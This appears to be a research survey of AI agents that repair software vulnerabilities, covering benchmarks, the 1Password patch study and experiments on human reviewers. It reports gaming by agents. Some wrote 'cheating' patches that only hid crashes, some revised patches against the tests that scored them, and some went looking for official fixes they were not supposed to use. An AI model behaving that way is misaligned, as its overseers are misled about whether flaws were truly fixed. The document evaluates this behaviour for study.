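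An agent usually starts from a crash report, which includes a stack listing the functions that were active when the program crashed. mruby's compiler had already finished, so none of its functions appeared there. Meta found the same difficulty when it tested AutoPatchBench, its own set of flaws, where an earlier step had often corrupted the program's data before the crash. Meta also saw more "cheating", its word for patches that hide a crash, when a model had to retry within the same conversation.

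An agent can also look at the right code and then edit something else. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 flaws that the research tool PatchAgent had failed to repair in any of ten runs. For 9 of them, the tool never found or examined the place the developers had changed. For another 9, it examined the right line but then moved to nearby code. For the other 6, it stayed on the right line but wrote patches that did not compile or stop the crash.

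Flaws whose repair lay outside the crash stack were harder for *Prism* (2026), a newer research agent, to fix. It fixed 13 of 21 such flaws (62%) from a US government competition, compared with 64 of the other 71 (90%).

### Stricter checks in 2025

Three benchmarks from 2025 tested patches for more than resemblance to the developers' fix, but they used different criteria. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) required only that the original exploit fail. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also tested the project's normal functions. Meta's AutoPatchBench added ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' repaired program.

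| Benchmark | Date | Flaws tested | Stopped the exploit or crash | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPatchBench | April 2025 | 113 in C and C++ | About 60% | 5–11% |
| VulnRepairEval | September 2025 | 23 in Python | 22% (best model) | 22% |
| PATCHEVAL | November 2025 | 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python | 27% (best system) | 23% |

The rows are not comparable because the flaws, the models and the help given to the models all differed. The gap between the last two columns within each row is more informative. It is small in PATCHEVAL, where unit tests rejected 8 of the 61 patches that had stopped the exploit, and very large in AutoPatchBench.

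VulnRepairEval's best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired only 5 of 23 flaws, even though the check was lenient. Most failures occurred because a model looked in the wrong place or wrote a patch that the software could not apply. DeepSeek V3 reported no vulnerability in 87% of cases. People write incomplete fixes too. One repair to PyYAML, a Python library for reading data files, left another way to run an attacker's code, which needed a second CVE.

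In PATCHEVAL, Gemini 2.5 Pro without an agent produced patches that passed the tests for 52 flaws on its first attempt, and for 122 when it could see the test results and retry for up to five rounds. It is unclear how many of the additional 70 patches are correct, because the model revised them against the same tests that decided its score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could pass all their tests without fixing the flaw.

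Meta's comparison, known as differential testing, runs the patched program and the developers' version on the same inputs and looks for differences in their internal values. To evaluate it, security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had stopped the crash and survived fuzzing. They accepted 5 and rejected 39. The differential test passed all 5 accepted patches but also 7 of the rejected ones, so most of the 12 patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong.

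Those rates are weak evidence about current tools. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Meta's simple patch generator could change only one function, which it had to choose from the crash stack. The test set was also limited to a subset of AutoPatchBench's 136 flaws, each with a cause inside a single function.

### What experts found in the AIxCC patches

From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked on C and Java projects. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that they patched 43 of 70 known flaws, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, counts 63 flaws in the scored projects, most of them written for the competition so that models could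 not have seen them already.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 flaws to two agents under laboratory conditions. For 53 of them, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a patch that compiled, stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests. Two experts checked each patch and found that 20 of the 53, or 38%, were wrong. MultiRetrieval, a simpler agent using the same model, passed the automatic checks on 57 flaws, but 26 of those patches were wrong.

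Some of the errors would be easy to miss. Several patches limited the number of times an infinite loop could run, which stops the program from hanging but leaves the faulty logic in place. One patch to libavif, an image library, prevented the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. In one case the agent removed a call that released memory, so the program leaked memory instead.

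The competing systems varied much more. The winner, Atlantis, had 84% of its patches accepted, and Buttercup, in second place, had 79%. Artiphishell submitted only 11 patches and got all of them right, possibly because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes first. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had 32% and 23% accepted, but most of their bad patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, so these figures partly reflect the teams' submission strategies.

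Newer models do better on the same flaws. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, the group that built Atlantis, retested the flaws with ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026. The best combination correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. About 20% of its patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

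Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by cause, placing some in more than one group. The largest group, 55 patches, changed what the program normally does. For example, several agents correctly added a check for missing data but made the function return early, which skipped later steps. In the other groups, 38 patches treated the symptom, 28 added a check that was too weak, and 15 relied on a function or data type that the agent had misunderstood. Many agents' patches for Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, used a length value stored in the packet itself, which an attacker who sends the packet controls.

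Having a model choose between patches from different agents helped. Without being told which patches were correct, the model usually did at least as well as the best single agent. Three candidates were about as useful as ten.

Extra crashing inputs may not be enough to tell good patches from bad ones. Wang, Basque and colleagues compared their own agent, Kumushi, with Codex on 178 C and C++ flaws. The two had statistically indistinguishable results on the original PoC, the project's tests and new PoCs from a fuzzer. Experts then compared the patches for the 144 flaws where both agents passed, without knowing which agent wrote each patch. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and saw no difference in 37. The margin is statistically significant, though preferring one patch does not mean the other was wrong.

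### Patches that a model may remember

SEC-bench consists of public flaws with public fixes, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. Shen and colleagues found a likely example in OpenEXR, an image library. Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. The two patches differed only in a comment, an error message and one other edit.

Ordinary measures of text similarity can miss such a match, because a new comment or message makes two patches look less alike than they are. Shen and colleagues therefore designed a measure called DiffBLEU, which combines four scores:

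DiffBLEU = 0.3*B* + 0.3*W* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

- *B* is the overlap in short sequences of code between the two patches.
- *W* is the same overlap with extra weight for the programming language's keywords, such as `if` and `while`.
- *S* is the overlap in the structure of the code around the edits.
- *D* is the overlap in how data moves through that code.

Before comparing the patches, DiffBLEU removes comments and replaces literal text and numbers with placeholders. It also keeps added and deleted lines separate, since adding a check and deleting it would otherwise look alike.

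Shen and colleagues treat a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation. They set this threshold using 100 patches that three researchers had labelled by hand, then tested it on another 100. In the second set, every patch above the threshold was substantially similar to the developers' fix, compared with 1.1% of those below it.

They applied the measure to three models, each with and without an agent. Without an agent, the model received the faulty code and had to write a patch in a single attempt. With an agent, it could explore the whole project and test its work.

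| Model | Close match without an agent | Close match with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |

On average, about 25% of the agents' patches closely matched the historical fix, compared with 11% of patches from the models alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that access to more of the project helps a model reproduce material from its training data.

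However, DiffBLEU measures only similarity, so it cannot show where a patch came from. A missing length check may have only one natural repair, and an agent that tests its work will write more successful patches, some of which will resemble the developers' fix simply because they work. Memory could therefore explain 25% of the results, but the share it actually explains may be smaller.

Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in Java in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*. The 14 older models they tested repaired 15 real flaws more often than 41 artificial variants of them. This would be consistent with the models remembering the real fixes, but 28 of the 41 variants came from only four real flaws. If those four were difficult, they would lower the success rate on the variants even if the models remembered nothing.

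### How PatchBench tests a patch

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, which they released in September 2026, to make both shortcuts harder. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, covering 16 weakness types. The researchers started with historical flaws and kept only those whose original repair lay outside the crash stack. They also required the repair to be some distance from the crash, which they measured as follows:

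overlap = |*P* ∩ *C*| ÷ |*P* ∪ *C*|

One set contains the functions in progress when the program first reaches the code that the developers repaired, and the other contains the functions on the stack when it crashes. Their overlap is the number of functions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Every task has an overlap of at most one half.

To make remembered patches less useful, the researchers reversed each old repair in the newest version of the project where this still produced the flaw. They then changed the surrounding code but not its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables and rewriting loops, until the original patch no longer fitted. This seems to have worked, since between 0% and 1.4% of the patches from the three agents in the last table closely matched the reference repair. But the drop does not prove that memory explained the earlier matches, because PatchBench's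 tasks are also harder, and about 40% of the patches changed an entirely different place.

The researchers also reviewed every developer's repair by hand, removed unrelated edits and discarded tasks where the repair did not fix the cause. In one discarded case, a change to the graphics library Skia had altered how the test program read its input, so the PoC stopped working even though the flaw was still there.

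Each agent received the project's code, the crash report, the PoC and commands for compiling the program and running the PoC. The instructions told it to repair the root cause, and it could not search the web. Its patch then had to pass four checks:

1. No related crashing input may trigger a memory error. To find such inputs, the researchers fuzzed the vulnerable program for ten minutes with a tool that stays close to the path taken by the PoC, and for another ten with an ordinary fuzzer. The first method found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw and the second found 4.
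2. Harmless inputs must not trigger new memory errors.
3. On harmless inputs, the program must produce the same output as the researchers' own repaired version.
4. The program must pass every project test that the repaired version passes.

The third check addresses the error in the mruby example, which does not cause a crash. It compares only final results, such as decoded values or generated files. Meta's check also compared values inside the program, which can differ between two correct patches.

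### What PatchBench found

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, including the three highest-scoring AIxCC systems running newer models. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes all four checks. In the table, "related crashes" refers to the first check and "normal behaviour" to the other three.

| Agent | Original PoC | Related crashes | Normal behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
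| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
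| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

On average, the agents stopped the original proof of concept (PoC) in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. Testing with the PoC alone would have overstated their success by a factor of 1.83 and ranked them badly. OpenHands with GPT-5 came fourth in stopping PoCs but eighth in solving tasks, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same framework, which stopped far fewer PoCs.

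Every agent failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $15 per task, Codex's success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and it did not improve further at $25. The specialised systems Buttercup and RoboDuck used the same model as Codex but solved fewer tasks, in many cases because their own software failed to find the relevant code or ended the run early.

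Comparing outputs caught errors that every other check missed, and without it the average success rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and concluded that none had fixed the flaw. This is some evidence that, at least for Codex, the check does not reject good patches merely for being different.

Codex's patches stopped the proof-of-concept exploit in 207 tasks, but 81 of those patches failed a later check. In 41 of the 81, Codex had added a safeguard near the crash but left other routes to the flaw open. In RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, it enlarged one list just before the point where it would overflow, but the same bad values could still reach other lists.

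Other patches stopped all the known crashes but changed the program's results. Assimp, a library for reading 3D models, had a loop that skipped some surfaces without updating its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of surfaces in the finished model. Buttercup stopped a crash in nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, by deleting the block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that it rejected valid inputs.

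### How far the PatchBench results apply

PatchBench's success rates are probably lower than the same agents would achieve on an ordinary mix of crashes, because every task has its repair outside the crash stack, compared with 92 of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench. The choice of tasks affects the PoC figures less, since Codex stopped about 97% of PoCs in both test sets. The factor of 1.83 may therefore be smaller when more flaws are close to the crash.

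The checks can still pass a bad patch. Shen and colleagues reviewed the accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's left part of the cause in place. Excluding them would lower its success rate from 59.2% to about 55%. Twenty minutes of fuzzing cannot reach every path through a large program, and some of the bad patches changed behaviour that none of the inputs exercised.

The results also come from C and C++ programs whose flaws cause memory errors or similar faults that a testing tool can detect automatically. An SQL injection usually causes no crash, and a static alert usually comes without a PoC. Tools that fix web applications may make different mistakes. PATCHEVAL covers such flaws, but it used models from 2025 and did not compare outputs.

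Shen and colleagues ran every model at medium reasoning effort, so the models might have solved more tasks at a higher setting. Models released since the tests would probably do better than the agents in the table, given the progress on the AIxCC flaws between 2025 and early 2026. That improvement would barely show in results on the original PoC, because three of those agents already scored above 97% on it.

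## What wrong guidance does to an AI fixer

PatchBench's agents worked from an accurate crash report and a PoC that triggered the flaw. In practice, a fixing tool may also receive a scanner's explanation, a triage model's notes or a developer's guess about the cause, and any of these can be wrong. In August 2026, the password manager company 1Password published a study in which researchers gave AI agents correct guidance for some repairs and deliberately incorrect guidance for others.

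The study's overall success rate, 26%, made the news and drew heavy criticism. Its evidence about guidance holds up better.

### Six flaws and 6,480 patches

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested two models on six severe flaws in open-source software:

| Software | What an attacker could do | Severity (CVSS) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | Run code through instructions hidden in text the agent reads | 10.0 |
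| Spring AI, a Java framework | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, a messaging system | Run code after logging in | 8.8 |
| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's protective sandbox | 8.3 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Turn an ordinary account into an administrator's | 7.8 |

All six flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. As Hoodlet explained to Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, choosing recent flaws made the models less likely to remember the fixes. The researchers also wanted complicated repairs, so they chose flaws whose official patches changed several files, functions or code paths.

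The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5, working in Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code. Each worked in three modes: it wrote a patch in one go, revised its patch with the help of a validator, or explored the project freely. The researchers also wrote nine prompt templates for each flaw, which differed in tone, in instructions and in how accurate and complete the information was. They made 20 attempts at every combination:

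6 flaws × 2 models × 3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 6,480 patches

The agents were not supposed to use the official patches, but some went looking for them. An automated check of the transcripts flagged 400 such attempts. The researchers left these out, so the results cover 6,080 patches.

### Clean fixes, side effects and failures

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 1Password's revised account from October, sorts the patches into five outcomes. The last three together make up 53.9% of the patches, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the share for each.

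| Outcome | Original flaw | Side effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | None | 26.0% |
| 2 | Fixed | Changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| 3 | Not fixed | No new vulnerability | 49.3% |
| 4 | Fixed | Added a vulnerability | 2.3% |
| 5 | Not fixed | Added a vulnerability | 2.2% |

Only the first outcome counts as a clean fix. Patches with the second outcome closed the flaw but did something else wrong, such as rejecting valid input as well as malicious input. Some replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones, which lets through any value the list's author didn't think of.

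Most of the failures were incomplete repairs. *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」* (Yamashita 山下, 2026), a Japanese news report on the revised paper, describes agents that closed the route shown in the supplied test but missed a neighbouring route with the same defect. Others focused on the code at hand and missed related code in another file.

An attempt, including automated validation, cost $2.11 on average with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. At the overall success rate of 26%, that is roughly $10 per clean fix, not counting the developer's work to identify the clean patch among about four. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, quotes the researchers' argument that judging such a patch properly often takes as much understanding as writing one.

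### A fragile fix in Spring AI

Even a patch in the first category could be weak. In the vulnerable versions of Spring AI, user text could reach an evaluator, which runs short pieces of code called expressions. Full Spring expressions can call Java methods, including ones that start other programs, so an attacker could take over the server.

Suppose an application builds the expression `city == 'Paris'` from a city name that the user types. As in the SQL example, someone who types a quotation mark can end the text early and add code after it. Both models often responded to the Spring AI flaw by escaping selected characters in the user's input. In the city example, escaping the quotation mark would stop it from ending the text, so an exploit that relied on it would fail.

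But the evaluator could still run dangerous code. An attacker might find a character the patch did not escape, or another way to get text to the evaluator. The correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, so a malicious expression can do no harm even if it gets through.

1Password calls a patch "fragile" if it blocks the way to a dangerous operation but leaves the operation in place. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 37.5% of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. Hoodlet told Underhill that only about 17% of the clean fixes addressed the root cause. He probably meant 17% of all patches, since removing the fragile ones from the clean fixes would leave about 16% of the total.

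A fragile patch is not necessarily exploitable, because there may be no other route to the dangerous operation. But the next developer to add a feature could unknowingly create such a route.

### Correct, missing and incorrect guidance

The published figures on guidance use two different measures. The August figures, as Underhill reports them, are rates of "fix success", which apparently includes patches that fixed the flaw but changed the code's behaviour. The October figures cover only clean fixes.

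| Guidance about the repair | Fix success (August) | Clean fixes (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Incorrect | 15.2% | 15% or 7.4% |

The last cell has two figures because the October sources differ. 1Password says the share of clean fixes fell to 15% when agents were misinformed about the cause or the direction of the repair. Yamashita gives 7.4% for prompts that contained a plausible but wrong repair. The 15% may cover a wider range of mistakes, or it may be the August figure carried over from the other measure. The second explanation fits the rest of the table better, because 7.4% is a little under half of the August figure of 15.2%, and the other two clean-fix rates are also a little under half of their August figures.

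Wrong guidance hurt results more than correct guidance helped them on both measures. Compared with no guidance, correct guidance raised the August rate by about 15 percentage points, and wrong guidance lowered it by about 35. Agents sometimes followed wrong instructions even after their own tools returned contradictory information, much as the models in Liu and Gao's experiment accepted false assurances about the code.

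These rates give a rough idea of how accurate guidance must be to be worth passing on. Let *c*, *n* and *w* be the success rates with correct, no and wrong guidance, and let *p* be the share of guidance that is correct. An agent does better with the guidance than without it if:

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* > *n*, or *p* > (*n* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*)

- With the August rates, the threshold is (50.4 − 15.2) ÷ (65.0 − 15.2), or about 71%.
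- With the clean-fix rates and the 7.4% figure, it is (24.7 − 7.4) ÷ (31 − 7.4), or about 73%.

On these six flaws, guidance that was right two times out of three would have done more harm than good. Milder mistakes or easier flaws would lower the accuracy needed for guidance to help overall. According to Underhill, 1Password advises developers to leave out guidance they are unsure of.

Other kinds of detail seem to help. Underhill reports that fix success rose from 51.8% with the least detailed prompts to 76.3% with the most detailed, though the added detail did little to prevent new vulnerabilities. So a developer who doesn't know the right repair can still give the agent a full description of the problem.

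Scanners can supply wrong guidance too. For example, the usual advice for SQL injection does not suit the sort-order case described earlier, so an agent with that advice in its prompt would have to notice the mismatch and ignore the advice. The 1Password study doesn't show how often scanners do this, because the researchers chose the wrong guidance themselves instead of taking it from scanners.

### The models as graders

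The two models under test also graded the patches. Each patch received one grade from the model that wrote it, in a fresh session with a different prompt, and one from the other model. The researchers averaged the two grades because the models differed in how they graded their own work, but averaging cannot correct a mistake that both models make.

In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), the blogger Davi Ottenheimer points out that the researchers themselves reported serious grading errors in the body of their paper. The automated grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. Ottenheimer concludes that the automated graders were wrong one time in three, which assumes that the human reviewers were always right. But human experts can disagree about whether code is secure, as they did in the study by Lunghi and colleagues.

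The Copy Fail results are more damaging because the official repair was faulty. The Linux developers' first patch contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next change, but the graders used the first patch as their answer key. Of 783 patches by the two models, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught only 24. If the other 224 count as new vulnerabilities, the share of patches that added one rises from 4.5% to about 8%.

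The Chrome flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. About 40% of the patches with the right overall design only moved this mistake to another function. The graders accepted many of these as clean fixes, which inflates the 26.0% figure. Other errors could have lowered it, for instance if the graders rejected sound repairs that looked unlike the official ones. The net effect is unknown.

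Poor grading is much less of a problem for the comparison between correct and incorrect guidance. Suppose the graders confused fixed and unfixed patches at random, equally often in both directions, with an error rate of *e*. Then:

measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap

Random errors can only shrink the gap, and an error rate of 34% would shrink even a true difference of 100 percentage points to 32. The August figures differ by 50, so many of the disagreements with human reviewers must have followed some pattern, or concerned something other than whether the flaw was fixed, such as whether the program's behaviour had changed.

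Grading could have created a false gap only if the graders were too harsh on patches written under wrong guidance or too lenient on the others. Nothing in the criticism suggests that they were. Ottenheimer, who accuses 1Password of disinformation, accepts that the gap is too large for poor grading to explain.

### Prompts that ordered the wrong fix

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading. According to Wheeler, the company found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix and others prohibited testing. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings rather than the highest available.

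Wrong prompts account for only a small part of the low success rate, because even with verified guidance the agents produced clean fixes only 31% of the time. The complaint about wrong fixes is still a fair criticism of the overall rate, which is an average over prompts the researchers chose and would have been different with another mix. It would also be odd to blame an agent for a bad patch it was told to write. The other two complaints may explain more of the failures. Some agents with correct guidance may have been unable to test their work, and nobody has published results for the same flaws at higher reasoning settings.

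The guidance comparison deliberately used wrong instructions, which makes its result harder to interpret. An agent may apply a wrong fix because it was told to, without believing that the fix will work. An unattended fixing tool would produce the same bad patch whether it was obeying or deceived, but the remedies differ. Permission to disagree might help an agent that is only obeying, while one that believes the advice would need a better way to check it.

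Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, after excluding cases in which the agent appeared to have used the official fix. However, it thinks this figure greatly overstates how many patches repaired the vulnerability. The agents in PatchBench showed a similar gap between blocked exploits and real repairs. Trail of Bits' sample was about half the size of 1Password's.

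Trail of Bits has a stake in AI repair. It works with OpenAI on a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which covered 19 projects in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Mierczuk and colleagues used two patches from that programme as a case study in the limits of AI repair. Trail of Bits also built Buttercup, which won $3 million as the AIxCC runner-up.

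1Password has commercial interests too. It sells tools that control what AI agents can access, and the study was its new research team's first project. The company also uses AI to review its own code. *Scaling security reviews at 1Password* (Barker, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of security reviewers' reactions to that tool's findings were negative, which led the team to add a stage that investigates each finding.

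### No human baseline

Ottenheimer also objects that the researchers gave no baseline for the 26%. They did not ask programmers to repair the same flaws under the same conditions, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better.

The paper mentions two defective human repairs. One was the first Linux patch for Copy Fail. The other was in the web server freenginx, where the maintainers rejected a patch from Trail of Bits and wrote their own, which let a visitor crash the program. Ottenheimer scores this as zero out of two for the humans. Two cases are weak evidence of how often people fail, particularly since both came up because something had gone wrong.

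Other research does compare models with people. In *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined patches for more than 20,000 ordinary software issues and found that Llama 3.3, used without an agent, added nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the projects' developers did. Llama 3.3 is a much weaker model than the two in the 1Password study, and most of the issues had nothing to do with security.

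### Scholarship and 1Password's response

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the paper's scholarship. The paper cites only 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, and claims that there is very little prior work in its area. It does not cite Meta's AutoPatchBench, which tested much the same thing more than a year earlier. Hussain also found arithmetic errors and a diagram missing the markings its caption refers to, and objects to the paper calling comments from three people in the industry "peer review".

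Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, notes that all three of the study's authors came to 1Password from there. The missing citations are a reason to check the paper's calculations before relying on them, though they don't change any result. Knowing the earlier work might also have improved the study's design. For example, Meta's differential test doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

In October, 1Password revised the paper and its public summary. Hoodlet is not an author of the revision. The original title referred to "Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches", and the new one limits the claim to patches for "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities". 1Password says it modelled constraints a developer might plausibly face, such as default settings, cost limits and mistaken information, and concedes that these may have held the agents back.

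The company has also released its software and all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, so anyone can regrade the patches without relying on the two models. Ottenheimer notes that the count of 248 faulty Copy Fail patches came from a direct comparison of code, which others can repeat.

The revision kept the main percentages but described the original hypothesis differently. In August, the researchers wrote that they had expected the models to leave the flaw or add a new one more than 30% of the time. In October, they wrote that they had expected a success rate above 67%. The same result therefore looks expected in the August version and surprising in the October one.

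### Why the 26% does not apply to other flaws

The 6,080 patches are weaker evidence than they appear, because they all target the same six flaws. More attempts at Copy Fail make the success rate for that flaw more precise, but they don't show how often a seventh flaw would be fixed. 1Password reports that success varied considerably between flaws. If the six rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a figure assumed only for illustration, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 21 points either side of 26%. That interval also assumes the flaws were chosen at random, but the researchers deliberately picked complicated ones.

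Results were far better on other flaws in Team Atlanta's tests, where the best combination of agent and model correctly repaired about 71% of the AIxCC flaws. The two evaluations used different instructions, programs and standards of correctness, so neither number is a general success rate for AI repair.

Many readers saw the 26% or 54% figure without these limits. CyberScoop's headline, *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, omits the complexity of the flaws, though the article mentions it. 1Password's own research page also applies the 54% figure to "AI-generated patches" in general. A typical scanner alert, such as the SQL injection on the profile page, needs a one-line change, and the study provides no estimate for repairs like that.

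The choice of flaws matters less for the guidance comparison, because the same models attempted the same six flaws with each kind of prompt, and a hard flaw lowers the success rate under every kind of guidance. The size of the effect could still differ for other flaws. On a one-line repair, an agent might recognise bad advice more easily, or it might have so little trouble without help that only bad advice could make it fail. CyberScoop notes that the researchers also did not test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at rejecting a wrong instruction.

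## How reviewers judge suggested fixes in experiments

A bad patch from an AI fixer does harm only if someone merges it. Most tools leave that decision to a reviewer, so a good reviewer could compensate for a weak fixer by rejecting its bad patches. Few experiments have tested whether reviewers do this, and most of the participants were students. No published experiment appears to have given professional developers a mix of correct and incorrect patches from a 2026 model.

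### Automation bias and disuse

Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on a tool. Liu and Gao, who borrowed the idea for their tests of language models, distinguish two kinds of mistake it causes in people. In an error of commission, someone follows incorrect advice, such as by merging a patch that leaves the flaw open. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the tool did not report it. The opposite of automation bias is disuse, or relying too little on a tool. It often follows false alarms, as when a developer dismisses a real alert out of habit.

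A single acceptance rate cannot reveal either problem. Suppose a tool proposes 100 patches, 60 of them correct, to three imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Accepts correct patches | Accepts incorrect patches | Correct patches merged | Incorrect patches merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 90% | 54 | 36 |
| Careful | 90% | 30% | 54 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 30% | 30% | 18 | 12 |

The trusting reviewer accepts the most patches overall and merges three times as many bad ones as the careful reviewer. The dismissive reviewer merges no more bad patches than the careful reviewer but rejects 42 good ones, compared with the careful reviewer's 6. Experiments therefore need to measure acceptance of good advice separately from acceptance of bad advice, but few do.

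Reviewers' satisfaction with AI output is not a reliable measure of its accuracy. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use coding assistants, found that they rely on AI output for security-sensitive tasks without checking it enough. It also cites research in which experts usually preferred AI-assisted summaries of security incidents, although more than half of the summaries needed factual corrections. People can become complacent when a tool is usually right, and overruling it takes effort.

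### Whether students recognised wrong patches

*On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether reviewers detect bad patches. The patches came from seven repair tools that predate the use of language models for code repair, so the results are better evidence about reviewers than about current patches.

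In one experiment, 72 Master's students in Amsterdam examined patches for seven flaws in Java projects and classified each patch as correct, partially correct or wrong. A partially correct patch removed the flaw but might break something else. Most of the students had never looked for vulnerabilities before their course. All the patches had passed the available tests, so the students had to judge the code itself.

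Papotti and colleagues report that the students recognised 43.3% of the wrong patches and 24.3% of the correct ones. Their counts for individual patches give a similar figure for the correct patches but a much higher one for the wrong patches:

| Actual quality | Students called it wrong | Partially correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
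| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

Papotti and colleagues conclude that code review is an effective, if expensive, way to filter out bad patches, but their counts suggest a less favourable reading. The students called most patches wrong, including more than half of the correct ones, so much of their success with wrong patches came from general suspicion. They could tell the difference to some extent, since they were about twice as likely to call a patch correct when it was, but only 39% of the patches they called correct actually were.

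Some correct patches looked suspicious because they deleted code. One flaw in Apache Commons Compress, a library for archive files, could make a program loop forever. Some students rejected the patches that removed code because they thought the program needed it, while others saw that the code served no purpose. A reviewer cannot tell whether deleted code was needed just from how the edit looks. In the PatchBench tests, one agent stopped a crash by deleting code that the program did need.

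The students also had to adopt one patch for each flaw, even if they disliked all the options. Three of the seven flaws had no correct patch, which partly explains why 55% of the adopted patches were wrong. For the other four flaws, students adopted a correct patch 51% of the time, compared with the 36% expected from random choice.

Before the students knew anything about the tools, they most often adopted patches from SeqTrans, the only one designed for security. It supplied 36% of the adopted patches, although its patches were wrong for six of the seven flaws. Papotti and colleagues speculate that its edits resembled what students expected a security fix to look like. The order of the list may also have mattered, because students tended to adopt patches shown earlier.

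### Choosing between two sound patches

In a newer experiment, language models wrote the patches, but none was known to be bad. For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues recruited 111 Master's students and 14 professionals. They excluded students who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks, which left 79 students and all 14 professionals.

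Each participant examined four real flaws in open-source Java projects. One let a crafted archive write files outside the intended folder, two caused infinite loops, and one let a crafted XML document expose sensitive files. For each flaw, the participants compared a patch by GPT-4o with one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They knew only that both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests, not that AI had written them. They rated six aspects of each patch on a five-point scale, chose the better patch and explained why.

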